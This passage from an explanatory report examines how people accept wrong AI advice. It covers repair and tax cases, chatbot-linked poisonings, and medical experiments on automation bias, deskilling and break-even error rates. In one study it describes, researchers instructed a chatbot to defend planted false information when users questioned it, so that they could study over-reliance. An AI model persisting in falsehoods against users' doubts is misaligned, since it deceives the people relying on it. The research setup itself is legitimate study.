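Even taken at face value, an average saving of $115 leaves little room for expensive mistakes. If a serious mistake costs $1,852, it cancels the savings from about 16 repairs:

$1,852 ÷ $115 ≈ 16

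AI-guided repairs would then lose money overall if more than about 6% of them ended in a mistake of that size. This is only an illustration, because the $1,852 comes from home improvement rather than cars, and the $115 may already reflect some failures. The 17% of users whose advice failed did not necessarily suffer any damage, and the most common next step was to call a mechanic.

AI advice can also save people money on repairs they don't do themselves. In ConsumerAffairs' *I used ChatGPT to help diagnose my truck repair*, the owner of a 2004 Chevrolet Silverado describes asking ChatGPT about a dealership's estimate for brake work. ChatGPT suggested requesting a discount on labour because the mechanic would be replacing the pads, rotors and calipers at the same time. The dealership took $350 off.

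This is also one person's account, so it calls for the same caution as the mechanics' videos. But the risk was much lower than in Wu's field, because if the suggestion had been wrong, the dealership would have refused and the owner would have paid the original price. ChatGPT also advised that replacing all four calipers was reasonable on a truck of that age, and a qualified mechanic still did the work.

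### Tax and bookkeeping

The British evidence on tax comes mainly from a survey of accountants and bookkeepers by Dext, a company that makes accounting software. TechRound reported that half of the respondents knew of businesses that had lost money by following incorrect AI advice. The losses included penalties, missed allowances and incorrect payments. Of those surveyed, 46% said they regularly saw errors in business expenses, 41% in VAT (the UK's sales tax) and 35% in personal tax planning. Businesses often discovered the mistake only when HMRC, the tax authority, wrote to them.

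"Half of accountants" does not mean half of businesses, or anything close to it. An accountant sees many clients, so even a rare problem will reach a large share of accountants. Suppose that each accountant has 100 business clients and that 0.7% of businesses have lost money this way. The chance that an accountant has at least one such client is then:

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

The real rate could be higher or lower, and two accountants may have had the same business in mind. The survey also gives no figure for the losses.

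Dext has an interest in the result. Its vice president Paul Lodder used the findings to contrast "specialist tools built for accounting" with general chatbots that lack a business's financial details. The respondents also have an interest, since 68% said clients had suggested that AI could replace accountants. TechRound doesn't report how many people responded or how Dext chose them.

TechRound reports that 93% of accountants who come across AI errors spend up to 10 hours a month fixing them, but its breakdown (44% for up to 3 hours and 39% for between 4 and 10) adds up to only 83%. The survey is reasonable evidence that accountants are seeing AI mistakes, but weak evidence about how many businesses lose money. A tribunal decision that set out the chatbot's answer, the tax return and the penalty would be much stronger evidence for an individual case.

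### Bromide, mushrooms and baby milk

A report in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* describes a man who consulted ChatGPT while trying to cut out table salt and began putting sodium bromide on his food instead. After three months he went into hospital with bromide poisoning and was treated for psychosis, according to TRT Haber's summary. Bromide is chemically similar to the chloride in table salt, but it builds up in the body and disrupts the nervous system.

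The man was clearly injured, and a pharmacist or doctor could have warned him against bromide, but the chatbot's role is less certain. TRT Haber attributes the switch to AI guidance but does not reproduce the conversation. The chatbot could have correctly said that bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, and the man could have taken that as dietary advice. In that case, he misread the answer, though a good answer would still have warned him not to eat bromide.

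In a 2026 poisoning case in China, a user photographed mushrooms growing in a residential compound, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao identified them as shaggy mane, an edible species. The user ate them and suffered acute kidney failure. Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, said the same answer had warned of a poisonous lookalike and strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild, as 星島頭條's *豆包錯認雞脾菇︱網民無視警告照食險送命* (2026) reports.

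If Li's description is accurate, the user accepted the chatbot's identification but ignored its advice about the danger. This is still over-reliance on the identification, but the advice was much more specific than the small print above Wu's spraying plan.

Another health story about Doubao is disputed. A couple in Nanning reportedly limited their month-old baby to 60 ml of milk per feed on its advice, even though older relatives urged them to give more. A doctor found the baby was gaining too little weight and said 80 to 100 ml would have been normal. Doubao's operator called the story a rumour. It said its own tests had not produced such advice and that the family had not shown anyone the conversation, according to HK01's *家長跟豆包AI建議每餐餵嬰兒60ml奶？*. The baby seems to have been underfed, but without the conversation nobody can tell whether the advice was wrong or the parents misunderstood it.

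### Why a lay user cannot easily tell good advice from bad

Wu trusted the app's spraying plan because the app had seemed reliable on questions where errors are hard to see. A farmer who fertilises a few days early or late may never notice the difference, so mediocre advice on timing can look good for a year. That experience was a poor guide to the risk of the spraying plan, because the wrong herbicide kills the crop at once.

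Appearance does not help people spot bad advice either. Doubao's operator says older people in particular find its answers authoritative because of their tidy layout and definite tone, according to HK01's *豆包對低認知人群有權威性？*. Wu's plan named four products, and the technicians blamed only one of them, but neither the layout nor the general warning at the top distinguished that product from the others.

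An expert can also notice what an answer leaves out. The mechanic working on the Honda knew to check the power supply before replacing the switch, but most drivers would not know that a step was missing. Drivers may also lack the words to describe the fault, and Schmid notes that ChatGPT's answers depend heavily on the user knowing the right part names and asking the right questions.

Asking again sometimes brings out the missing information. When Wu went back to the app after his seedlings died, it named fomesafen as the cause, but by then he had told it that something was wrong. Shi asked Doubao about the burial date a second time and got the opposite answer, with no basis for choosing between the two.

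People without expert knowledge can check some advice against sources outside the conversation. The airline passenger could have read the refund rules, and Wu could have called the hotline or asked the shop that sold the herbicide. Advice about car faults is harder to check because the evidence is inside the car. A driver who has never used a voltmeter will probably have to pay a mechanic to find out whether the chatbot was right, which uses up some or all of the $115.

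## What do doctors do when the AI's advice is wrong?

In experiments, doctors followed much of the wrong advice AI gave them, even though their training should make them better than the sesame farmer at recognising wrong advice in their own field. In several of these experiments, they still did better with AI than without it. Medicine has the strongest experiments on how people respond to wrong AI advice, because researchers can pick cases with a known diagnosis, control what the AI shows the doctor and score the answer.

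### Errors that researchers planted

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions and ordinary reference sources for each one.

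Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

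These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained planted errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the averages also include doctors who never saw the bad advice.

Every doctor in the trial had taken 20 hours of training, so the results show that the training did not make them immune to flawed advice, but not whether it helped. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. The sample was small, and the results cover only 44 of the 50 people listed as enrolled in the registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial,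 which tested whether warning cues reduce the effect of flawed advice.

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a much larger drop among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They thought a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

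| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group lost 37 points. The wrong suggestions may not have caused the whole drop, because radiologists working without AI would have misread some of the same images. The researchers acknowledged that they had not made that comparison, Diagnostic Imaging reported.

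Doctors may not defer to AI more than they do to human experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. This suggests that part of the problem is how people respond to any advice when they are unsure.

An AI system can also mislead a doctor by failing to flag a cancer. In one study, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) each interpreted 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also spent less time looking at those images, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. These trained specialists made the same omission error that Skitka found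 among students in a flight simulator. However, the sample was tiny, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI mistakes.

### Errors that the AI made by itself

Planted errors may differ from those a real system makes. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by showing 28 pathology experts the output of a working AI model, including its mistakes. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the model's estimate shown. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

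The percentage matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if too few of the cells in a sample come from the tumour. The researchers used 25% as the cut-off and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the cut-off. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

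By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with its help. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. An AI system can therefore make estimates more accurate on average without improving the decisions based on them.

The 7% switch rate mentioned earlier is these 38 judgements as a share of all 560 estimates. Many of those estimates came with good advice, so the rate among those with wrong advice must be higher. But some experts would probably have changed their minds on a second look even without AI, and we can't tell how often because no group repeated the task unaided.

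The experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the time pressure of a countdown (19 cases each). But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Overall, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own initial estimate (0.44 compared with 0.55 in the statistical model). Those with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

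*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice that appears while the doctor is talking to the patient. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could then submit up to three diagnoses of their own.

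After adjustment, at least one of the three was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

The assistant also ran in the background of the other 120 consultations, where the doctors could not see it. These consultations show how often doctors reach the same diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its suggestions, a comparison that most experiments on wrong advice leave out. The figures below for right suggestions assume that the assistant was right whenever the researchers did not class it as wrong.

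| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| When the AI was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors who saw the AI's wrong suggestions accepted them 57% of the time, but doctors who could not see them gave the same wrong answers 40% of the time, so the acceptance rate overstates the AI's effect. The difference of about 16 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09 after adjustment). Seeing a right suggestion made doctors about 18 points more likely to give that answer. Wrong suggestions therefore changed doctors' answers about as much as right ones did, which gives little sign that the doctors could tell them apart. Doctors still did better overall with the AI because it was right more often than wrong.

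The assistant seemed to help most with hard cases. Doctors' accuracy with it was 43.9 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points lower in the easiest quarter. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers judged a case's difficulty by how well the study's unaided doctors did on it. If those doctors did well on a case by luck, it counted as easy and made the assistant look worse.

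The overall benefit may also be smaller in a real clinic, since the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys, which makes the assistant.

### Does it help to see the AI's reasoning?

A doctor who can read how the AI reached a wrong diagnosis might find the faulty step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's answers in different formats. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

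| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | Change in their accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 65% (first choice) | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

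The higher figure in each range is for cases where the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's errors. The results support this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Some of the 12.2 points must also come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well in all three formats, the reasoning made no significant difference.

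The acceptance rates are also based on only four to seven errors in each format, because GPT-4 was 65% to 80% accurate over 20 cases. One persuasive mistake could therefore shift the rates a lot. Still, the effect of the list is large enough to take seriously. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital five cases each of rare blood disease. For each case, the doctor made a diagnosis from the admission record, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and answered a third time after reading the model's reasoning. They found no benefit from the reasoning.

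The suggestions significantly improved the answers of doctors who had just finished residency and of senior doctors from other specialties. Blood specialists did not improve significantly, but they had started from a much higher level. After seeing the suggestions, the four groups no longer differed significantly.

When the list left out the correct disease, the doctors' second answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were about 46 times as high as when the list included the disease. The reasoning did not help, and for the third answer the odds were 54 times as high.

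These ratios are less dramatic than they look because they combine answers that got worse with answers that only failed to improve, and a doctor has little chance to improve when the list omits the right disease. They are also very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the first of about 6 to 5,868. The study is good evidence that bad suggestions cancel the benefit of AI, but weaker evidence that they make doctors perform worse than they did without it.

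The doctors rated the model's output as less useful when it had missed the disease, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone had spotted the error in time.

### How often can the AI be wrong before it does net harm?

*Augmentation or erosion?* objects that the error rate in Dratsch's experiment, where 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, is far higher than that of AI systems in clinical use. In the Pakistani trial, half the cases came with planted errors. The error rate matters because doctors who follow most wrong advice will still make few extra mistakes if the advice is almost never wrong.

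The objection is strong for breast screening but weaker for LLMs on difficult cases. GPT-4's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of Spitzer's cases without any tampering, and the Madrid assistant was wrong in 36% of the consultations where doctors could see it. These were hard cases, but doctors are more likely to ask for help with hard ones.

Some systems in routine use have also performed badly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

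Frequent mistakes may put doctors on guard, so an experiment with many AI errors could understate how readily they accept a rare one. Wrong directives were rare in Skitka's simulator, for example, and students followed most of them.

A simple calculation separates the doctor's response to wrong advice from its frequency. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, and let *A*_right and *A*_wrong be the doctor's accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong. The doctor's overall accuracy with AI is then:

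(1 − *e*) × *A*_right + *e* × *A*_wrong

Call the doctor's accuracy without AI *U*. The AI neither helps nor harms when the two are equal, and solving for *e* gives the break-even error rate:

*e*\* = (*A*_right − *U*) / (*A*_right − *A*_wrong)

If the AI is wrong more often than *e*\*, the doctor would do better without it. In the earlier invented example of a hundred decisions, accuracy was 93.75% with right advice (75 of 80), 40% with wrong advice (8 of 20) and 70% without advice:

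*e*\* = (93.75 − 70) / (93.75 − 40) ≈ 44%

The advice in that example was wrong 20% of the time, so using it was worthwhile.

Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy with right and wrong advice but not unaided accuracy, so the figures for *U* below are illustrative assumptions.

| Radiologists | *A*_right | *A*_wrong | Assumed *U* | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 70% | 16% |
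| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80% | 6% |

Experienced radiologists resist bad advice much better than inexperienced ones, but on these assumptions they need a more accurate AI to break even because they have less to gain when it is right. The result is very sensitive to *U*. If the inexperienced radiologists were right 75% of the time without AI, their break-even rate would fall from 16% to 8%.

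The formula also assumes that doctors working alone would do equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. In practice, a case that misleads the AI often misleads the doctor too, as the hidden suggestions in Madrid showed. A more general version compares the gain in accuracy when the advice is right with the loss when it is wrong:

*e*\* = gain / (gain + loss)

The Madrid totals give a rough estimate of the break-even rate from real data. When the AI was right, seeing its suggestion raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 64% to 82%, a gain of 18 points. Across all consultations, 79 of 140 first diagnoses were correct with visible suggestions and 61 of 120 without. Subtracting the diagnoses that matched a right suggestion shows how doctors did when the AI was wrong. They were correct in 6 of 51 consultations (12%) with visible suggestions and 14 of 47 (30%)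 without, a loss of 18 points. Because the gain and loss are equal, the break-even rate is about 50%. The AI was wrong in 36% of consultations, which fits the finding that it helped overall. The numbers are small, so the true break-even rate could be well above or below this estimate.

### Trials of AI in real clinics

The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI analyses images and is not an LLM. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

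If relying on the AI made radiologists miss tumours, more cancers would probably appear between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance but shows no sign of harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused illness.

MASAI's results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. The trial measured the screening programme as a whole, so it does not show how the Swedish radiologists behaved when the AI was wrong. They may well have made some errors by following the AI, but its help outweighed any such errors.

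*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, an LLM chatbot, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients before they saw the specialist and wrote a report with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists took an average of 15 seconds to read it. Consultations with patients who had used PreA were 28.7% shorter than with patients who had not (3.14 minutes compared with 4.41).

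Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that specialists were copying from the chatbot, PreA. They trained a program to distinguish the clinical notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not, and it did little better than chance. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content.

The PreA trial is evidence against wholesale copying, but it didn't measure how specialists responded when PreA was wrong. A doctor can accept a wrong diagnosis and write it up in the usual style, and a few such cases among hundreds of notes would hardly change the overall pattern. The specialists also seem to have used the suggestions. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

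Doctors can also gain little from advice that is mostly good. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

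The doctors using GPT-4 would have scored higher if they had submitted its answers, which suggests under-reliance. But part of the gap may come from the prompts, because the researchers had refined theirs for the test of GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own, often with little practice. The trial did not measure how often doctors saw a correct suggestion and rejected it.

Models have improved greatly since then. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* covers a 2026 study in *Science* in which an LLM did better than physicians on reasoning tasks, though the study still called for trials in real clinics. A more accurate model gives doctors wrong advice less often, but it also makes ignoring the advice more likely to be a mistake.

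### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

Regular use of AI might also change how well doctors work without it. During a colonoscopy, AI software can highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. It helps while it is on. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The four centres, all in Poland, introduced the software in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The study covered September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’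 tumor detection skills, study finds*.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were still about 31% lower, HMP Global Learning Network reported.

The doctors may have come to depend on the software's prompts and searched less carefully without them. But the comparison was not randomised, and the patients or working conditions may have changed between autumn and winter in ways the researchers did not record. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss of skill. Other research points the other way. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a colonoscopy study by T. Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal".

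If the Polish finding is right, it complicates the break-even calculation, because a fall in unaided accuracy, *U*, raises *e*\* and makes the AI look more worthwhile even though neither the AI nor the patients' results have improved. To avoid this, a hospital would have to measure its doctors' unaided accuracy before introducing the AI.

### Documented harm to patients

Most of the experiments on wrong advice used written cases, stored images or virtual patients, so nobody was hurt. The best-documented effects on real patients come from older software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases. In 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control heart rhythm or prevent clots.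 Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

The same article predicts that LLMs will cause similar errors, such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient with a cryptococcal infection. But it is hard to find well-documented cases in which a doctor followed an LLM's wrong advice and a patient was harmed. The man who ate sodium bromide and the user who ate poisonous mushrooms had consulted chatbots themselves.

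More cases may emerge. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, had received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. These claims and referrals do not establish that the AI was wrong or caused an injury, and they may not involve LLMs.

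The shortage of cases is weak evidence that LLMs are safe for doctors to use. Unlike a lawyer who files an invented citation, a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may leave no record of it. The notes may include only the diagnosis, and if the patient gets worse, the error will look like any other misdiagnosis unless someone saved the chatbot's answer.

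## Why do people accept wrong answers from AI?

People may accept a wrong answer from AI because it looks right or because checking it seems like too much trouble. Researchers have proposed several more specific causes, including persuasive wording, self-doubt and a belief that someone else will catch the error. More than one cause can apply at once, as with Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*. The AI gave him fake cases that resembled real ones, he had poor access to a database for checking them, and a colleague was going to sign the brief. Most experiments on these causes used students or people recruited online, with little at stake, so they are better evidence that a cause exists than of how strong it is in a law firm or a hospital.

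### Fluent and confident wording

An AI model usually gives an answer even when a person would admit to not knowing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice, which was almost always wrong.

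In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with AI declined 3%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, although the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

These experiments compared AI advice with no advice, not fluent advice with clumsy advice, so a one-word answer might have had the same effect. A study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) is better evidence about wording. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), the study found a gap between how reliable LLM answers are and how reliable users think they are. Users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence.

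### Anchoring and self-doubt

People who see an answer early may stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring is hard to distinguish from trust, because people who copy an answer they trust also end up close to it. If anchoring were the main reason people accept wrong answers from AI, those who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's should seldom accept them.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to AI advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which kind it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants, who had been reminded that errors could kill children,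 could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). Accuracy across all disagreements fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. People were more likely to switch if their first answer was wrong, but most first answers were right, so switching introduced more mistakes than it corrected.

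Self-doubt probably made participants more likely to accept wrong answers from the AI. In the first experiment, those who accepted them had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so this is only a correlation.

Participants also had some reason to defer to the robot. Someone with a confidence of about 50% is close to guessing, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 versus 2.85 out of 5). The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants which answers were correct, so they had little chance to discover that its advice was worthless. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they can't show whether people would have deferred less to a person.

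### The effort of checking

The earlier rule for when to check an answer assumed that a check always finds the error. Most checks miss some, so a fuller version is that checking pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The new term, *d*, is the chance that a check finds the error. As before, *p* is the chance of an error, *L* the loss if it goes undetected and *c* the cost of the check.

Suppose an accountant asks an AI tool 1,000 tax questions a year. An undetected error costs $2,000. Checking an answer takes $30 worth of time and finds 80% of errors. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80, so the accountant should check. As the tool improves, the value of a check falls:

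| Share of answers wrong | Value of a check | Worth $30? | Errors per 1,000 answers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $80.00 | Yes | 50 | 10 |
| 1.8% | $28.80 | No | 18 | 18 |
| 1% | $16.00 | No | 10 | 10 |

The tool's error rate has fallen from 5% to 1.8%, but more errors get through because the accountant has stopped checking. Each error had a 20% chance of getting through when the accountant checked, and now all of them do. Stopping makes financial sense, because at the lower error rate, checking every answer would cost $30,000 a year and prevent only $28,800 of losses.

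The rule goes wrong if people judge an unusual case by the average one. An error in most of what Wu, the sesame farmer, had asked his chatbot would have cost little, but the loss from a wrong answer about the weedkiller (*L*) was about $22,200. Even if only one such answer in 100 were wrong, a check that found 80% of errors would have been worth about $178, far more than a phone call costs.

People also have to estimate *p*, the chance that an answer is wrong, and they learn about errors mainly by checking. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the psychologist Sophie Nightingale says that users who stop questioning AI "don't ever get to the ground truth." They can then underestimate *p* for years.

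### What users do when the AI is wrong

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at how 77 people from two universities clicked, scrolled, typed and copied while using a chatbot, for signs that they had not checked its answers. The tasks were to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The researchers planted a false ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, and instructed the chatbot to defend them.

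The researchers divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches and compared them with how much false information each person had kept. They found five patterns:

- **Copying:** When planning the trip, people who kept more errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
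- **Reading the task:** People who kept fewer errors tended to read the instructions or the article before turning to the chatbot.
- **Going back to the chatbot:** In the ranking task, heavy relievers on the chatbot consulted it for each item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing:** In the article task, people who kept fewer errors changed particular words and sentences instead of moving large blocks of text.
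- **Doubting but giving in:** Nine people in the ranking task hesitated, questioned the chatbot and accepted its answer anyway. One of them wrote that "it convinced me".

The people who doubted the answer made the effort to check it (*c* in the formula), but they asked the same chatbot. It had been instructed to stick to its errors, so their chance of success (*d*) was close to zero.

The study shows which habits are associated with over-reliance, but not what causes them. People may copy whole paragraphs because they trust the chatbot, are bored or are short of time. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and made the tasks hard enough that participants would need it to finish in time. Some of the patterns come from very few people, in one case a group of seven.

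### Trust built by earlier correct answers

People should be less willing to use an AI tool the more often they see it fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

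| Failures seen | Average bid | Expected reward at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 of 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is $0.50 multiplied by the success rate. Bids fell along with the expected reward, but by only $0.06 compared with $0.20. All three bids were also below the expected reward, which looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance. However, participants may have bid low because they disliked the risk of losing money, or because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted their skill.

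Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple work seems unpredictable. People bid an average of $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants in this experiment saw every failure and a summary of the results. At work, people often see only the errors that cause trouble, so their trust may fall even less than these bids did.

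*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that trust in AI predicts who follows its wrong advice. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give either the correct answer or the tempting one at random. In the first experiment, participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

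Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But they rated their trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

Like other acceptance rates, the 79.8% overstates how much the advice influenced people, so accuracy is a better measure. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

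### Time pressure

People often blame a lack of time for unchecked work, as Feldman did in *Flycatcher*. A deadline does make it harder to find time to check, but the experimental evidence for this explanation is weaker than one might expect.

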